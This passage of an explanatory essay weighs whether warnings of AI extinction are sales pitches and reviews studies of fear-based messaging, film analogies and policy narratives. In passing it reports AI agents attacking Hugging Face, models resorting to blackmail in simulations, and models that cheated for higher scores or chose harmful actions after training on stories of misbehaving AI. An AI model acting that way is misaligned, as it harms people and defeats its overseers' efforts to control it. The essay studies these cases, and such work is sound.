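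Some of the strongest warnings now come from people who want to put the AI companies out of business. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They want governments to ban the building of superintelligence, and a ban would destroy much of what investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for. They have books to sell and an institute that depends on donations, but these financial interests are small and not tied to the success of AI.

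Hinton and Coxon gave up salaries when they resigned, but employees of technology companies often keep shares when they leave, so resigning doesn't always end a person's financial interest. A resignation is better evidence that people believe what they are saying than that they have nothing to gain from it, because they could have kept their jobs and any shares by staying quiet.

The behavior of other industries is also evidence against the idea that companies warn of danger in order to sell. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint to American regulators, which alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that regarded danger as good publicity would have less reason to suppress such reports. And if Coxon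 is right that executives are more frightened in private than they admit in the press, they are understating the danger.

A defender of the sales-pitch argument might reply that companies want to choose which dangers people hear about. Talk of a vague future catastrophe that a company is working hard to prevent may make it look powerful and responsible, while a report that its current model failed a particular safety test makes it look careless. On this view, a chief executive could talk freely about extinction and still stop employees from talking to regulators. This is a reasonable explanation of OpenAI's alleged agreements, but an ordinary company's dislike of leaks could also explain them.

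Warnings from outsiders can't refute Serazio's version of the argument, because he is describing the effect of such warnings, not the motive behind them. Even Yudkowsky may, without wanting to, persuade some investors that AI is the most powerful technology in history. To measure the effect, researchers could show investors or business customers the same description of an AI company with and without a warning of extinction, then ask what they would pay for its shares or products. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

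### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

A roofer who says that your roof is about to collapse would profit from repairing it. That's a good reason to get a second opinion, but the roof may still be about to collapse. Similarly, Anthropic has an interest in selling shares, but whether its warnings about AI are true depends on how the systems behave.

The more a company gains from warning that its product is dangerous, the less its warning alone should change anyone's mind. Suppose a company would give this warning in 80 out of 100 cases where the product was dangerous, and also in 80 out of 100 cases where it was not. The warning would then be no evidence of danger, and a listener who started with a 5 percent estimate of the danger should keep it. If the company would give the warning in only 40 out of 100 cases where the product was not dangerous, the same listener should raise the estimate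 to nearly 10 percent.

Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Their record deserves scrutiny, but researchers have also erred by expecting too little. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Ignoring people who work in AI altogether because of their bias would also mean losing what they know and outsiders don't, including what unreleased models can do.

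People who play down the danger can also be suspected of financial motives. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Andreessen invests in AI companies that regulation might hold back. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute their reassurances as well as Amodei's warnings, leaving open the question of how dangerous AI is.

Seymour says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it could not form a plan to wipe us out. If he is right, extinction caused by such a model is a fantasy, whatever the motives of the people who warn of it. But a system that reliably takes steps towards some result can be dangerous whether or not it has goals in his sense. Researchers can watch for that behaviour directly, and some of the evidence no longer depends on the word of the companies that built the models. For example, anyone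 who suspects OpenAI of boasting about its agents' attack on Hugging Face can check with Hugging Face.

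## Do apocalyptic messages win support for action or turn people away?

People who read or hear that AI could cause extinction usually become more worried about AI, at least for a while, and researchers have found little sign that the message drives them away. But in the one test that made people choose between warnings about AI, those about extinction came last. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these messages leads people to act, for example by writing to a legislator.

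### What a warning does to people's views

The best-designed test is an experiment on 1,200 Americans, described in Johanna's University of Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A control group read no article, and three other groups each read a different one. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it escaped control. The "fear" article covered only the dangers, the "hope" article emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and a mixed article moved from fear to hope.

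The fear article raised readers' sense of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. The fear article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, the hope article slightly more than the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Readers found the fear article less credible. People were more willing to support regulation if they thought it would work.

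Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution, because the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so something other than the emotion may have caused an article's effect. But the control group and random assignment make this stronger evidence than a survey taken before and after a speech.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found that it made little difference. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, they gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Ninety-seven people read it and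 passed a comprehension test. Another 718 read neutral explanations of language models or of systems that recommend films and products.

The table shows how average answers changed on five-point scales. The neutral column gives a range because there were four neutral packets.

| What people were asked | Change after "Doomsday" | Change after neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for society? | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
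| Can testing make AI safe? | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Could humans lose control of AI? | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Hou and colleagues found very strong evidence for the first two falls in the Doomsday group but judged the third result inconclusive. Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in every group because the second survey used different and more extreme statements, such as that humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off. It fell only slightly among the Doomsday readers, less than in any other group, which suggests that the packet made them more worried than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison, and they did not ask whether anyone wanted new laws.

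In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. The median estimate of how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

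People who chose to attend a talk with that title were not representative of the general public. Even before the talk, their typical estimate was far above AI researchers' 5 percent. There was no control group, so some of the change may reflect politeness to the speaker or second thoughts about the question. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left unconvinced, the talk would look more persuasive than it was. Soares, one of the two authors, also wants the public to accept his argument.

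Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised it and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, but it makes sense that an argument has most effect on people hearing it for the first time. *Effective AI Outreach*, a campaigner's report of a pilot study with 100 participants, similarly found that short explanations increased concern about AI and support for regulating it.

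### Extinction against other worries

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose from each set the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

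Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms people can picture in their own lives. They also name three barriers to talking about extinction.

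1. People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to the beliefs they already have, so they may reject the message.
2. People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months will be about a thousand times larger in five years, but few people would guess so, and a forecast of very fast progress in AI therefore feels unrealistic.
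3. People pay more attention to information they can connect to themselves. Most have worried about a job or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI. The first barrier is the most doubtful. Many Labs 4, a large project that repeated a classic terror management experiment, failed to reproduce the original effect. Johanna's participants also became more worried after reading the frightening article, although under the theory many of them should have dismissed it.

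The test behind the ranking had no control group, so it can't show whether any of the messages works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would persuade five. The extinction message would lose every comparison, but it would still add five signatures compared with sending no message. A high score also doesn't guarantee action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

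All four authors work for campaigning or policy organisations. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in showing that campaigns can work. But they believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last.

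Trippenbach and colleagues intend their strategy to reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Anger about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, and those measures would also help against larger dangers. They accept that legislators might stop at parental controls, and California did pass separate laws on companion chatbots and catastrophic risks.

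The ranking and the experiments conflict less than they appear to. A warning about extinction could increase concern and still be less persuasive than a warning about jobs. Even if it is the weaker message, it doesn't seem to undermine the stronger ones, since Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people care less about present harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues' better argument is about priorities. In the survey Jain describes, nearly all the voters who thought extinction likely left AI off their list of top issues. Convincing more people of the danger may achieve little if those who already believe in it don't vote accordingly. Support for rules is already widespread. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation, and that their support for oversight held up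 when pollsters worded the questions differently. Campaigners lack people who care enough to press for those rules.

### A real incident

Catastrophe can be discussed in concrete terms. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what happened when the firm changed the script between rounds.

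In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the script told the story of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that a danger they had considered speculative now seemed real.

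This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people respond to concrete examples, but it weakens their case against talking about extinction. They ran their test nine months before the attack, when campaigners had fewer real incidents to describe. A message that starts with the attack and then explains how a more capable system could cause more harm might have ranked higher.

The evidence is still thin. Engagious does not report how many people took part, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. The firm made other changes to the script, so the incident may not be the only reason for the result. In July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks.

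### Should a warning mention the Terminator?

Among other changes, the August script openly admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films and series, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek*. Many people who warn about AI would have advised against inviting the comparison.

In a 2021 podcast interview, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, gave the usual reason for thinking apocalyptic stories turn people away. She thought science fiction had harmed efforts to reduce AI risk, because anyone who pictures hate-filled robots carrying guns will find the whole subject absurd. Yudkowsky has complained that the press often illustrates the subject with the Terminator. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that films help people imagine losing control of AI, but worry that audiences will associate a takeover with superhero villains and not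 with policy.

In 2022 a blogger called skluug replied to Piper that the public is right about the basic idea that machines could one day overpower us and have aims that conflict with ours. Campaigners who reject the comparison to the film make listeners feel foolish for having understood the point. They also sound evasive when they deny any resemblance and then describe machines wiping out humanity.

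Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper, sided with skluug in the Slow Boring article *The case for Terminator analogies*. He argues that the useful part of the films is the back story about Skynet, the defence computer. Millions of people have seen the films, while few will read a book by Bostrom. Yglesias also thinks the series is realistic about politics. In the second film, the heroes try to prevent the disaster by destroying one company's research, but in the third it turns out that they only delayed it. Yglesias points out that a military competing with Russia and China would not simply give up on such a weapon.

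He suggests that an AI safety researcher who is asked "Like the Terminator?" in small talk can say yes, explain that the worry is about the defence computer and not the androids, and then move on to the real problem. Campaigners against autonomous weapons similarly came to favour raising science fiction early and then moving on from it.

Yglesias notes that researchers who dismiss the danger dislike the films, and takes this as a sign that people who fear it should embrace them. This argument is weak, because those researchers may dislike the films for misleading people. The comparison also has a flaw that a quick correction may not fix. In the films, human soldiers can fight the machines and win, whereas worried researchers fear a system so capable that nobody would get the chance.

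The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but it gives little support to the fear that mentioning a film always ruins a warning. Bingaman and colleagues found that pictures of menacing film machines did not by themselves change people's support for AI, but the accompanying text did. Engagious's script became more persuasive in the same round that it included an admission of the resemblance, although the Hugging Face story is the more likely cause. Drezner notes that the investor Ian Hogarth used *Jurassic Park* and the shoggoth in a 2023 essay warning about AI. Two months later, the British government chose Hogarth to lead its new AI safety taskforce.

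A good test would give people the same warning with one of three openings. One would not mention films, another would insist that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and the third would accept the comparison and explain which part of the film matters. Researchers could then ask participants how credible they found the speaker and what they think the danger is, since a warning could persuade people but leave them with the wrong idea of the danger, such as an army of androids.

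### Asteroids and nuclear war

The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies existential risks, has described asteroids as a case where films helped win support for action. In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both about saving the Earth from a collision, came out in 1998. Both American parties supported efforts to find dangerous asteroids, and astronomers have since found nearly all of the largest ones that come close to the Earth.

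The timing suggests that the films helped but were not the main cause. Congress had asked NASA to study the danger before the comet hit Jupiter, and NASA set its goal of finding 90 percent of the largest nearby asteroids in the same year that the films came out. But in 2009 NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year on the search. The search budget reached $40 million in 2014, long after the films' release. Ord himself doubts that people working on other risks can repeat the success. No company makes money from asteroids, for example, so nobody had a commercial reason to fight the search.

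About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that successfully mobilised the public, but the evidence on whether it changed opinion is mixed. Researchers at George Washington University polled people before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views on nuclear policy. The campaign to freeze the number of nuclear weapons was also well under way by then, and had brought hundreds of thousands of people to a rally in New York in June 1982. The campaign may therefore have contributed as much to the film as it gained from it.

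Trippenbach and colleagues have to explain why a film about nuclear war could work if messages about another existential threat do not. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, and it is another reason to think that real incidents matter more to a campaign than invented ones.

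Films may have more influence through a single powerful viewer than through the public. Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, but he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so the film's part is uncertain. The effect of *WarGames* is easier to trace. The film helped by prompting a question that experts could answer. After watching it in June 1983, Reagan asked his most senior general whether someone could really break into military computers. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was worse than Reagan thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

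### Do the stories narrow the choice of policies?

A message can win support for the wrong action. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a text from each of three camps and argue that the main stories about AI each make the future look fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy.

| Text | What will happen otherwise | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | A worldwide "off switch" for its development |
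| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by Marc Andreessen | Regulation and fear cause stagnation | Free markets and faster innovation |
| *Research Philosophy*, by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded | AI deepens existing inequality | Research led by the communities it affects, and refusal to build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev think each story makes people overlook other options. A proposal to inspect hospital software every year seems irrelevant if the only choices are a global halt and extinction, and harmful if any rule threatens prosperity. They want governments to monitor how AI systems perform in use and adjust the rules as they learn. They think existing policies, like the stories, assume a predictable future. President Biden's 2023 order, for instance, imposed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which assumes that more computing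 power means more danger.

Their paper describes the stories better than it shows their effects. They examined only one manifesto from each camp, and manifestos usually present a single remedy. They also say it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers. Some of their own evidence counts against their argument, since they praise Britain's AI Security Institute for combining work on catastrophic dangers with work on nearer ones. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey also seem to see options between the extremes, since they preferred safeguards to either one.

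Narrowing the options is not always a mistake. People in a burning building are right to focus on getting out rather than on revising the fire rules. A halt deserves most of the attention if Soares is right about superintelligence, and much less if he is wrong. Someone who objects to his story because it leaves so few choices still has to show that other choices would work.

### Stories as training data

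Another argument for restraint is that the stories may affect AI systems, which learn from what people write. Amodei's worry that tales of rebellion could teach a model to rebel was speculative, but researchers have begun to test the idea. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents claiming that AI models cheat to get higher scores. The documents contained no examples of how to cheat, yet the model cheated more often afterwards. A year later, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch with different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were much smaller than today's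 leading systems, so the size of the effect in those systems is uncertain. Even a large effect would be a poor reason to stop discussing the danger, because people can't prevent a failure that nobody is willing to describe. AI companies can instead leave the frightening stories out of the training data or, as Tice's results suggest, add many more about machines that behave well.
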